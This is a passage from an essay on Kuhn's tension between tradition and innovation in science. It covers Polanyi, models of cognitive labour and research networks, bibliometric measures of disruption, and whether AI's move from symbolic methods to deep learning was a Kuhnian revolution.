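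Polanyi illustrated the discipline with experiments that Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished British physicist, published in 1947. Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire transferred up to a hundred electron volts of energy to it. Polanyi thought this, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the results or thought them worth repeating. Polanyi thought they missed nothing by ignoring the work. They were apparently right in this case, but they might have ignored a correct result for the same reasons. Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good work for a time, and thought science had to take this risk to keep out cranks and frauds. It had happened to his own theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, which other scientists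 rejected for more than a decade.

Polanyi's version of the tension applies to every piece of research. Even when no revolution is under way, a chemist who submits a routine paper has to satisfy some standards that favour tradition and others that favour innovation. Those that favour tradition carry more weight, since an implausible paper may never be published, while a plausible and useful one can be published even if it surprises nobody. Heinze and Münch report that Polanyi saw a general bias in science towards refining existing knowledge.

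The two men also justified tradition differently. Polanyi believed that scientific orthodoxy guides novices towards contact with reality, which then gives them independent grounds for opposing the orthodoxy. Kuhn did not think science was moving towards a true account of nature, so he defended commitment because it helps scientists solve puzzles and find where their theories fail.

Jacobs (2006), in *Michael Polanyi and Thomas Kuhn*, argues that Polanyi probably influenced *Structure*. Kuhn had heard Polanyi lecture in 1958, the year before the Utah conference. In a 1967 letter, Kuhn said that Polanyi's writings had given him encouragement rather than substance, but he allowed that the lecture might have helped him think of paradigms as concrete examples.

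### Mastery and loyalty

Kindi defends Kuhn against the charge that he wanted scientists to be uncritical. On her reading, scientists in a tradition still criticise and argue, but by established rules. Without a shared idea of what is normal, she writes, there would be no tradition to overthrow, only unrelated speculations. She also thinks Kuhn corrected the romantic picture of the lone genius by treating creativity as the work of a community.

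The same idea appears in writing about art. The philosopher Stanley Cavell, a friend of Kuhn's at Berkeley, thought that only people who have completely mastered a convention can know how to improve it, and that attempts to conserve a practice can change it deeply. The critic Clement Greenberg claimed that no artist had ever made a significant innovation without first grasping the conventions that he changed or abandoned. Copernicus fits Cavell's description well. He complained, among other things, that Ptolemy had departed from the ancient principle that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles.

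Greenberg's claim, if true, shows that innovators have to understand a tradition, but not that they have to believe in it. A scientist who expects a theory to fail can still learn it well enough to know precisely what it predicts, as Poisson did with Fresnel's. Kuhn's argument requires loyalty as well as mastery, and its best support is that people without loyalty may give up on a difficult puzzle too soon. Kindi is persuasive about the value of mastery, but her examples from art do little to show that innovators also need loyalty.

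### When scientists work in teams

Andersen (2024) argues in *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* that Kuhn relied on assumptions about science that held when individuals worked within isolated disciplines. His argument therefore may not hold for today's more collaborative and interdisciplinary research, and she examines how different ways of organising teams affect it.

The discovery of Neptune took a theorist in Paris and observers in Berlin, who could follow one another's reasoning because they were all astronomers. But in a team from several disciplines, a biologist may be unable to check a statistician's methods. The philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in the 1980s that scientists in this position have to trust their colleagues, because they cannot fully judge the reasons behind the results. If the team gets a strange result, the biologist may not know whether it challenges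 a biological theory or comes from a mistake in the statistics. No member has the complete set of precise expectations that Kuhn thought necessary for recognising an anomaly.

A mixed team also has an advantage, since a member from another field can bring a newcomer's fresh view while the specialists supply the detailed knowledge. To combine the two, the members have to learn enough of one another's subjects to question the results, which takes time away from their own puzzles.

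## Models and data on tradition and risk in research

Kuhn left open what mix of traditional and innovative scientists a profession needs. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) turned this question into a problem with a calculable answer. He credited the problem to Kuhn's essay on theory choice.

Kitcher imagined that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence favoured the phlogiston theory by 51 to 49, and that an experiment by Lavoisier at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist always worked on the better-supported theory, the whole profession would switch theories as soon as the news arrived. Kitcher argued that with the evidence so evenly balanced, chemistry would do better if some chemists worked on each theory.

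### Ten researchers and two methods

Suppose that ten researchers want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. Five people using method A have a 0.6 chance of success, and five people using method B have a 0.3 chance. Adding more than five people to a method doesn't improve its chance. If all ten choose A because they can see it is better, the group's chance is 0.6. If they split evenly, the group fails only if both methods fail, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 if the outcomes are independent. The group's chance of success is then 0.72. Kitcher simplified his algebra by assuming that the two methods cannot both succeed, which would raise the figure to 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Under either assumption, the group does better if half its members use the method that all of them consider worse.

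Extra people usually add something, though less and less. In one of Kitcher's versions, a method's chance of success with n people is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the most it could achieve with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. If there are N people in all, the best number to put on method A is

n = (kN + ln p_A − ln p_B) / 2k.

With ten people, k = 0.5 and the same values of 0.6 and 0.3, the formula gives about 5.7, so six people should use A and four should use B. The group should put everyone on A only if B is much less promising, there are few people, or extra people help very slowly.

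Nobody in a real science assigns people to methods in this way, so Kitcher asked what would make them divide the work themselves, and his answer was ambition. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, and that three people are now enough for either method. With seven people on A and three on B, each person on A has a 0.6/7 chance of the prize, or 8.6 per cent, and each person on B has a 0.3/3 chance, or 10 per cent. Anyone who switched methods would have only a 7.5 per cent chance, so the division is stable.

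Ambition does not always lead researchers to split between the two methods. In the original example, where each method needs five people, someone on B has a 6 per cent chance of the prize and could have 10 per cent by moving to A, so the even split collapses. A split can also be stable but hard to reach, because someone who moves from A to B alone may have no chance of making B work. Kitcher suggested that powerful laboratory heads could help, since they can move a whole team at once.

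The model supports Kuhn's footnote about the professional group, because it shows how a group can spread its risk without any member having to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast. It does not support his claim that deep commitment produces innovation, because the people on method B need only want the prize. Everyone in the model also agrees on what would count as success, which is more typical of normal science than of a dispute between paradigms. Kitcher extended the model to rival theories, but only by assuming that a theory that overcomes all its anomalies is true, an assumption Kuhn would have rejected.

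### Can scientists share too much?

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each method's prospects from the start. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, considered researchers who can learn how good a method is only by trying it.

In his introductory example, four medical researchers compare a familiar treatment with a new one. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment he or she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck each of them gets a result that has a probability of 0.4 if it is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

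By Bayes's rule, each such result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. Her own result reduces them to 1.29, a probability of about 0.56, so on that evidence alone she would keep using the new treatment. Her colleague's result reduces the odds to 0.86 and the probability to 0.46. All four researchers now prefer the familiar treatment, and because further work on it provides no evidence about the new one, they never return to the new treatment, even though it is better. The chance of two such unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

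Zollman then ran computer simulations of larger groups. In some, all the researchers saw each other's results, while in others they formed a circle and each saw only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups reached agreement much faster, but the circles more often agreed on the better treatment. In a circle, a run of bad luck discourages only a few people, and the rest keep testing the new treatment long enough to correct the error.

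Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) repeated the simulations with a much wider range of settings. Zollman had given the worse treatment a success rate of 0.5 and the better one 0.501, so the two were extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment's success rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525. The advantage also shrank as groups grew or researchers collected more data at a time. At Zollman's success rates, a fully connected group of 100 chose correctly in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the circle chose correctly in every run but took 1,977 rounds.

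Limited communication therefore helps only when a problem is hard and evidence is scarce. That range is narrow, but it may include some of the cases that interested Kuhn, such as revolutions in very small specialties and the early choice between Ptolemy's system and Copernicus's. For the puzzles of normal science, the simulations suggest that researchers should share their results freely.

Rosenstock and colleagues also pointed out that an unpopular option can survive without researchers ignoring good data, as long as some of them are stubborn or explore options they think inferior. Here the models come closest to Kuhn's own argument, because a stubborn researcher who looks unreasonable may be useful to the group. But Kuhn wanted nearly everyone in a mature science to be committed to the same paradigm, whereas in these models stubbornness helps only if each rival option has some stubborn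 supporters.

Zollman's best-known historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining, but he had used a stain that does not show them well. On the usual account, his study persuaded the profession to give up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the English-language literature of the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Early investigators had blamed the wrong microbes, others could not reproduce their results, and treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed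 to work. If they are right, the case does not show that a widely read paper misled a profession, and Radomski and colleagues doubted that better examples would be easy to find.

The effect has some experimental support. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews several experiments in which volunteers searched for the best solution to a problem and could see some of the other participants' attempts. Limiting what they saw sometimes improved the group's performance by making people try more varied solutions. The experiments provide little evidence about how scientists behave, because the volunteers had no careers to protect and had not spent years learning a tradition.

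### How often do researchers take risks?

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, set out to measure Kuhn's essential tension in biomedical chemistry. They used 6,455,756 abstracts from MEDLINE, a database whose indexers list the chemicals that each article discusses. If two chemicals appeared in the same article, Foster and colleagues counted this as a link between them. They then sorted the links made from 1983 to 2008 into three types:

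- a repeat, which joins two chemicals that an earlier article had already joined;
- a new link, which joins two known chemicals for the first time;
- a jump, which involves a chemical that had not appeared before.

In 2007, for example, one article made a new link by reporting that a small protein fragment protects nerve cells against the poison kainic acid.

Repeats made up 85.8 per cent of all links, new links 12.4 per cent and jumps 1.8 per cent. These shares hardly changed over the period, although the number of chemicals in the database grew enormously. The ratio of unexplored to known links rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Foster and colleagues concluded that researchers were concentrating more and more on established knowledge. That conclusion depends on treating every unexplored pair as an opportunity. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of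 chemicals, and most pairs may not be worth studying. Kuhn would have added that researchers use a paradigm partly to decide which pairs are worth studying.

Riskier articles received more citations on average. Those that only repeated known links received 8.38, those with a new link but no new chemical received 11.00, and those with a new chemical received 12.90. Citation counts also varied more among the riskier articles.

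Whether risky projects bring more citations on average also depends on how often they fail. Since 8.38/11.00 is 0.76, a researcher who cares only about citations should look for new links if such a project is at least 76 per cent as likely to be published as a repeat. For jumps the figure is 65 per cent. Foster and colleagues thought the true chances were probably lower, in which case the cautious strategy brings more citations on average. This is plausible, but they had no data on it, because failed projects leave no abstracts.

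They suggested that researchers still take risks in the hope of exceptional success. To test this, they compiled a list of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry and examined 241,176 articles that the winners published in the thirty years before their awards. The winners made jumps more often than other researchers. They also made more new links between chemicals in the same cluster, a group of chemicals that often appear together in articles and that roughly matches a subfield. Such links extend existing knowledge in a subfield, so this result fits Kuhn's view that important innovations often come from people who work within a tradition.

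The study gives good evidence that researchers face the conflict Kuhn described, between safe work that keeps a career going and risky work that may bring recognition. It cannot show whether safe work leads to discoveries, as Kuhn argued it does. It would count an article reporting a shocking result about two well-known chemicals as a repeat, and a routine test of a new compound as a jump.

### Mostly conventional, with a few surprises

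Brian Uzzi and colleagues came closer to testing whether tradition and innovation work best together. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), they studied 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. For every pair of journals in a paper's references, they measured how much more or less often other papers cited the two together than expected by chance. Two physics journals would be a conventional combination, while a physics journal and a child psychology journal would be an unusual one.

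Papers that drew mainly on very conventional combinations of earlier work but included a few unusual ones were the most likely to become highly cited, at about twice the average rate. Teams were 37.7 per cent more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to familiar material.

This pattern fits Kuhn's view better than that of the psychologists at Utah who praised divergent thinking, because papers that were unusual throughout did less well than papers with a conventional core. But the unusual combination may not have caused the success. A paper that cites two distant fields may attract readers from both, and so gain citations without being more important. Reference lists also don't measure how committed authors were to any tradition.

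### Has science become less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scientific papers had become steadily less disruptive between 1945 and 2010, and patents between 1980 and 2010. They measured this with the CD index (for "consolidation" and "disruption"). Curry and Waltman (2026) explain the idea behind it in *Disruption eruption*. A paper seems to have broken with the earlier work it relied on if later papers cite it without also citing that work, and to have built on that work if they cite both.

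To calculate the index, one looks at papers from the five years after the paper in question came out. Let F be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

If six later papers cite the paper but not its references, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. The index can range from −1 to 1.

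A paper that is disruptive by this measure need not start a revolution in Kuhn's sense. A paper that overthrows no theory, such as the one on the double helix, can score as high as one that replaces a paradigm. The index can also miss revolutions, because its five-year window is too short to capture an idea that wins acceptance as slowly as continental drift did. Once a solved problem has become an exemplar, scientists learn it from textbooks and may stop citing the original paper.

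Even a real decline in the average disruption score would not necessarily mean that science is in trouble, since normal science mostly consolidates earlier work. The average would also fall if scientists wrote as many disruptive papers as before but many more routine ones.

The decline itself is in dispute. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that when a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the highest possible score. A fault in the plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers with this score from one of the 2023 charts, although they remained in the analysis. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents became much smaller.

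Most of these scores seem to come from errors in the databases. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers with the top score and no recorded references, and found that 93 did have references. As record-keeping improved, such entries became rarer and the average score fell. The critics concluded that the original charts reflected the quality of the records rather than the disruptiveness of science.

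Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, accepted that the charts were wrong but defended the finding. They complained that the critics had relied on SciSciNet, a free database that contains many things other than research papers, including editorials, obituaries and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss. Web of Science, the database used in the 2023 study, contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had looked up and had recorded the references properly for 45 of them. Park and colleagues argued that some important papers really have no references, so removing all such papers would discard breakthroughs. They pointed to nearly 100 other studies that had found a decline, and to a few that had found the opposite in young fields such as AI.

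They then repeated their analysis with the critics' own correction for papers without references, and the average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They described this as roughly the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel prizewinner, and as enough to move a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile. Most scores are therefore bunched closely together, since a change of only 0.082 on a scale from −1 to 1 takes a paper past almost half of all papers. This may partly explain why one side sees a large decline and the other sees almost none.

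*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. The critique now has a more cautious title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption" (VUB, 2026). In another announcement, VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, still attributes almost the entire decline to missing references.

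Other researchers doubt that the index measures innovation. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, were responding to a paper in *Science* that had used the index to find that scientists' work becomes less disruptive as they age. The paper linked this pattern, which fits Planck's view of older scientists, to the absence of mandatory retirement. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) reports that Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors came to a similar conclusion about the social sciences, where a high score often means only that authors have renamed an old idea or failed to cite earlier work. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not yet fully resolved but that a compromise might be emerging.

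## Has AI research had Kuhnian revolutions?

Whether artificial intelligence (AI) has had revolutions in Kuhn's sense depends on what its researchers took for granted, which solved problems they copied and why they changed their methods. Citation counts cannot show whether such a revolution occurred.

AI researchers try to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. AI became a field of its own in 1956, with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The methods most of its researchers use have changed at least twice since then.

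### From written rules to pre-trained networks

In symbolic AI, people write knowledge as symbols and rules for combining them, and the computer reasons by applying the rules step by step. The best-known products of symbolic AI were expert systems, which many companies tried in the 1980s. A medical expert system, for example, contains rules that link symptoms to possible diseases. A separate program, the inference engine, picks the rules that apply to a patient and draws the conclusions.

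In machine learning, a computer infers a relationship from examples that researchers give it. To predict pneumonia, researchers collect the records of patients with and without the disease and choose which features might matter. The program then adjusts a formula to make its predictions for these patients as accurate as possible. Most of the methods that became popular in the 1990s drew on probability theory, so people also call this approach statistical learning.

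Deep learning is a kind of machine learning that uses networks of simple artificial neurons arranged in many layers. A network learns by changing the strengths of the connections between its neurons. It finds features in the raw data, so nobody has to choose them. In a network that recognises photographs, the early layers may respond to lines and curves, and later layers to windows and doors.

A pre-trained model is a deep network trained on a huge body of general material, often by predicting the next word in a text, and then used for many different tasks. ChatGPT runs on such models. They use a design called the transformer, introduced by Google researchers in 2017, which relates each word in a passage to the others. This helps a model identify, for example, that "it" means the chicken in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired."

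Researchers compare such systems on benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a task, a set of data and a score, such as the share of words that a program transcribes correctly from recordings that were not used to develop it.

### How many paradigms?

In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2023) used Kuhn's framework to divide the history of AI since the 1960s into four paradigms. He thought each had run into a bottleneck that its successor at least partly removed.

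| Paradigm | What researchers built | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | If-then rules written by people | Getting reliable knowledge out of experts |
| Machine learning | Relationships learned from prepared examples | Choosing and preparing the features |
| Deep learning | Many-layered networks fed with raw data | Training a separate system for each task |
| General intelligence | Pre-trained networks for many tasks | Trusting systems that nobody fully understands |

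Dhar took a paradigm to be a set of theories and methods that a community accepts, which is close to Kuhn's wide sense. But he used "exemplar" for a general way of representing knowledge, such as rules or networks, whereas Kuhn used it for a particular solved problem. Even on Dhar's own definition, it is doubtful that the last change was a revolution, because he named deep neural networks as the exemplar both before and after it. Pre-training greatly changed what researchers hoped to do with a network, but changed how they built one much less.

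A bottleneck can also turn out to be an ordinary puzzle. In July 2023, Dhar reported that ChatGPT wrongly identified "it" as the trophy in a sentence about a trophy that would not fit into a suitcase because "it" was too small. In the 2024 version of *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, he noted that newer versions of ChatGPT got this right. Developers had solved the problem without changing paradigm.

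Cristianini (2014) stayed closer to Kuhn's narrow sense. He examined the contents of the longest-running series of AI conferences and argued that researchers convey their field's assumptions through the success stories they choose to tell. Newcomers learn from these stories which questions and answers are appropriate, so replacing the stories changes the field's goals and methods. He described the shift from symbolic AI to data-driven machine learning. His article came out of a 2012 conference track, so it does not assess the deep learning boom that followed.

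Others doubt that a successful method amounts to a paradigm. Kriegler (2022), in *Paradigmatic Revolutions in Computer Vision*, agreed that vision researchers had eagerly adopted deep learning but concluded that it could not fully constitute a paradigm for their field. This view is reasonable because a neural network's design, unlike Newton's theory of the planets, does not by itself give researchers any expectations about images, so they cannot use it to recognise an anomaly.

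This objection has become weaker for language models. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported "scaling laws" that predict how a model improves with more data, more connections and more computing power. In one of these laws, the error L in predicting text falls with computing power C as

L = aC^(−b),

where a and b are constants and b is about 0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. A model that missed this curve by a wide margin would be a surprise that called for an explanation. But the law predicts only how well the model performs, and offers no theory of language or intelligence.

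The term "paradigm shift" is now used very loosely. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of research on crowdsourcing, cites prompting pre-trained models as another source of paradigm shifts. Asking whether particular changes meet Kuhn's criteria is more useful. The move from symbolic AI to deep learning included two such changes. Statistical methods displaced symbolic ones in the late 1980s and 1990s, and deep learning displaced most other statistical methods after 2012.

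### Was there a consensus to overthrow?

*Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) describes the symbolic view as the dominant paradigm in the second half of the twentieth century. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), by contrast, calls AI in the same period a "proto-science" of competing tribes. Koch and Peterson's history draws on 45 interviews, archives and a count of 90,000 research papers.

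According to Koch and Peterson, the founders never agreed on what "artificial intelligence" meant. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built programs that imitated how people solve problems. John McCarthy wanted machines to reason by formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. Each group had its own students and research programme, and Minsky predicted that McCarthy's approach would fail. McCarthy admitted that the groups did not talk to each other as much as they should.

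Most of AI's founders agreed that a thinking machine should manipulate symbols. In Kuhn's terms, they shared a model of intelligence but few exemplars, since each group tested its ideas on its own small problems. The field was more like optics before Newton than like a mature science.

What they had in common was also partly a matter of who had prevailed. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a learning network called the perceptron. A simple perceptron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, answers 1 if

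w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the connections, and t is a threshold. Suppose the perceptron has to answer 1 when exactly one input is 1 and the other is 0. The four possible pairs of inputs then impose these conditions:

- for 0 and 0, t must be at least 0;
- for 1 and 0, w₁ must be greater than t;
- for 0 and 1, w₂ must be greater than t;
- for 1 and 1, w₁ + w₂ must not be greater than t.

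Adding the middle two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. Therefore no choice of weights will work, however long the perceptron trains.

Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general limits of this kind in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). An extra layer of neurons removes the difficulty in the example. One neuron in it fires if at least one input is 1, another fires if both are, and the output neuron gives 1 only if the first fires and the second does not. But researchers had no good method at the time for training networks with several layers, and Minsky and Papert thought that extending the perceptron would be "sterile". Many people took the book to show that neural networks were a dead end.

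The proofs did not establish that. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argued that this interpretation became the official one because symbolic AI was establishing itself as an institution, with its own funding and authority. Researchers close to the subject interpreted the results in different ways. Neural network research revived in the late 1980s, after David Rumelhart and others showed how to train several layers with backpropagation, and people rewrote the official history. Papert came to dislike the new version too. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert website, he complained that it gave him a part in a "romantic story" about two sister sciences.

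Kuhn would have expected the rewriting after a change of paradigm. The settlement of 1969 fits his account less well, because influences from outside science seem to have played a part. The mathematics was sound, but its implications for larger networks were unresolved, and money probably helped settle the question. For decades the US military's research agency, now called DARPA, gave large grants with few conditions to AI leaders at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT.

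### The failures of symbolic AI

Symbolic researchers expected methods that worked on small problems to work on large ones too. These methods often failed on large problems because the number of possibilities grew too fast. A chess position allows about 35 moves, so a program that looks four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, has to consider about 1.5 million sequences. If it looks eight moves ahead, it has to consider more than two trillion. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997.

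Expert systems failed in a different way. They could use only the knowledge that people had entered. Koch and Peterson mention one that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered a rule to exclude it. Rules that made sense separately could also produce absurd results together.

These failures resemble anomalies, since they violated what researchers had been led to expect. But researchers had no agreed theory of how many rules a machine would need for common sense, so supporters could always reply that it needed more. The CYC project was a long attempt to supply them by writing down everyday knowledge by hand, but it did not work as its designers had hoped.

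AI research certainly went through some kind of crisis. In the late 1980s the market for expert systems collapsed, grants became scarce and many researchers left for industry, in a period known as an "AI winter". John Makhoul, who worked on speech recognition, recalled that "AI" became a dirty word. Some leading researchers had also lost confidence in the paradigm, which is different from running out of money. By 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank were warning the public that expert systems had little intelligence.

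In 1986, two AI researchers, Partridge and Wilks, asked in *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?* whether it was helpful to describe AI in Kuhn's terms. They found normal science in the routine production of simple expert systems, and a crisis among academics. The crisis came from pressure to work as software engineers did, rather than from results that contradicted a theory. This meant specifying a problem completely before writing the program and then, ideally, proving the program correct. They thought this was impossible for a subject such as language, since people constantly say meaningful things that no specification covers. They thought AI researchers should instead develop a disciplined version of what they already did, which was to run a program, understand its faults and edit it.

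Later progress has confirmed half of this. Language models handle language very well, even though nobody wrote a complete specification of English for them. But developers achieved this by training networks on enormous amounts of text, not by patiently editing programs they understood.

Partridge and Wilks's report is itself an example of the arguments over fundamentals that Kuhn listed among the signs of crisis. But AI researchers had argued over fundamentals since 1956, and in a field without a settled paradigm, such arguments are not evidence that a crisis has begun.

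A competition decisively discredited symbolic methods, at least in speech recognition. In 1987 DARPA compared a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon with a statistical one from the company BBN by counting the words each transcribed correctly. Linguists had dismissed statistical models as "dumb engineering", but to everyone's surprise the statistical system won narrowly, and it won easily the next year, when more teams took part. Benchmarks then spread to other areas of AI. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks let researchers settle disputes that decades of debate had left open.

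### AlexNet as an exemplar

No comparable crisis preceded deep learning. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of statistical methods competed on benchmarks, and researchers made good progress with them. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the shift to 2013 and says that mainstream researchers largely failed to anticipate it. They had known about deep networks for decades but considered them computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. The absence of a crisis counts against the cycle Kuhn described in 1962, but not against his later view that a revolution can happen without one.

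The event that changed their minds was the 2012 ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled images, and entrants had to write programs that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. A program made an error if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. The best error rate in 2011 was 25.8 per cent. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, achieved 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. (Some accounts give 16.4 per cent, the figure for a version trained without additional images.)

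The field then changed quickly. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning. Koch and Peterson counted papers and found that research on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while research on other methods stayed level in a rapidly growing field. Supporters of deep learning also founded their own conference in 2013, and within a few years it was one of the three most influential in machine learning.

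AlexNet fits Kuhn's idea of an exemplar well. It was a concrete solution to a recognised problem, it drew researchers away from rival approaches, and it left them many problems to work on. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) describes how researchers took such a success as a sign that the same type of model would do well on many other problems. When a network failed, researchers adjusted its settings or blamed a shortage of data or computing power, much as astronomers kept Newton's laws when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit.

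It is less obvious why this result had such an effect when earlier ones had not. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland had already won four computer vision competitions with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012. Dotan and Milli point to the size of ImageNet. In 2010, the ImageNet competition used almost 1.5 million images, while its main predecessor had fewer than 20,000 images in 20 classes.

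Koch and Peterson conclude that deep learning prevailed because of benchmarks, large datasets and computing power rather than any major intellectual advance. AlexNet closely resembled LeNet, a network Yann LeCun designed in 1989. The main difference was that AlexNet's builders trained it on graphics processors, chips made for video games that perform many calculations at once. This let them increase the number of parameters, the network's adjustable numbers, from about 10,000 to 60 million. Darwiche (2017), in *On Model-Based vs Model-Blind Approaches to Artificial Intelligence*, similarly told an audience that the recent successes rested on technology more than fifty years old.

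They are right about the design but underrate the discovery that such a large network works. With roughly 1.3 million training images, AlexNet had about 46 parameters for each image. Researchers had learned from statistical learning theory to keep models simple so that the models would not fit the noise in their data. Yet very large networks predicted better than smaller ones. This did not refute the theory, which set upper limits on prediction error, but it went against the advice people had drawn from it. This result is the closest thing to an anomaly in the episode, and researchers took it seriously only after they had adopted the new method.

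### Changed standards

AlexNet's builders later recalled that, shortly before their success, the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his colleagues on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. A few years later, it had become difficult to publish anything that did not involve neural networks, according to The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*.

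Researchers had also changed how they judged a method. In the 1990s they often drew a learning curve, which shows how accuracy rises with the number of training examples. One method may do better with a thousand examples and another with a million, so the curve shows which methods learn well from little data. Papers on deep learning mostly replaced it with a table of final scores. Researchers also stopped trying to limit the computing power they used. By OpenAI's count, the amount used in the largest training runs doubled every two years before 2012, growing about 40 per cent a year. Afterwards it doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than elevenfold a year.

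Dotan and Milli argue that the two sides therefore had no neutral way to compare their methods. Testing methods with plentiful data and computing power favours deep learning from the start. They see this as incommensurability of standards only, since supporters of different methods understand one another's words.

The argument is sound for questions such as whether a small gain in accuracy is worth a much larger electricity bill. It explains less about AlexNet's win in 2012. Accuracy on a benchmark had been the field's main standard for a quarter of a century, and the groups that lost had accepted that measure by voluntarily entering the competition.

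The dispute over standards sharpened after deep learning became dominant. In a 2017 prize speech at a leading conference, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared the field to alchemy because people trained networks by trial and error without understanding why they worked. LeCun replied angrily that sticking to methods with a good theory, and ignoring others that work better, is like looking for lost keys under a street light because that is where the light is. Newton's supporters might have said something similar about people who rejected gravity because it had no known mechanism.

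Textbooks and courses should also change after a revolution, but reports on whether they did conflict. The Gradient's article criticized AI courses for often leaving out the older techniques completely, while Darwiche had found the curriculum almost unchanged in 2017. He may have judged too early, or the two accounts may refer to different courses.

### Reasoning that people could inspect

The clearest candidate for a Kuhn loss is explanation. If an expert system reached a strange conclusion, its users could list the rules it had applied and find the faulty one. A deep network spreads what it has learned across millions or billions of connections, and no one can read a meaning from any single connection. Dhar accepted that deep learning was far better than earlier paradigms at perception but poorer at explanation.

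The loss of transparency was real but smaller than it sounds. People could inspect each rule of an expert system but often failed to predict what a large set of rules would do. Some of the loss also came before 2012, since many statistical methods were already hard to interpret.

Researchers have since recovered part of it. Koch and Peterson's 2024 claim that large networks were completely opaque is now too strong, because researchers can identify some of the concepts a network represents and trace some of the steps in its calculations. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, although this text does not always reflect how they reached the answer. Dotan and Milli's remark that deep learning did less well at logical reasoning is out of date too. Systems built on deep networks now prove difficult mathematical theorems, and in some cases a program can check every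 step of the proof.

### Change in a technology

Many of the ways AI doesn't fit Kuhn's account disappear if AI changes as a technology does. Partridge and Wilks took the absence of contradictory results as strong evidence that AI was engineering. Simon called AI a "science of the artificial", with the goal of making something. Kuhn had limited his argument about tradition and innovation to basic science.

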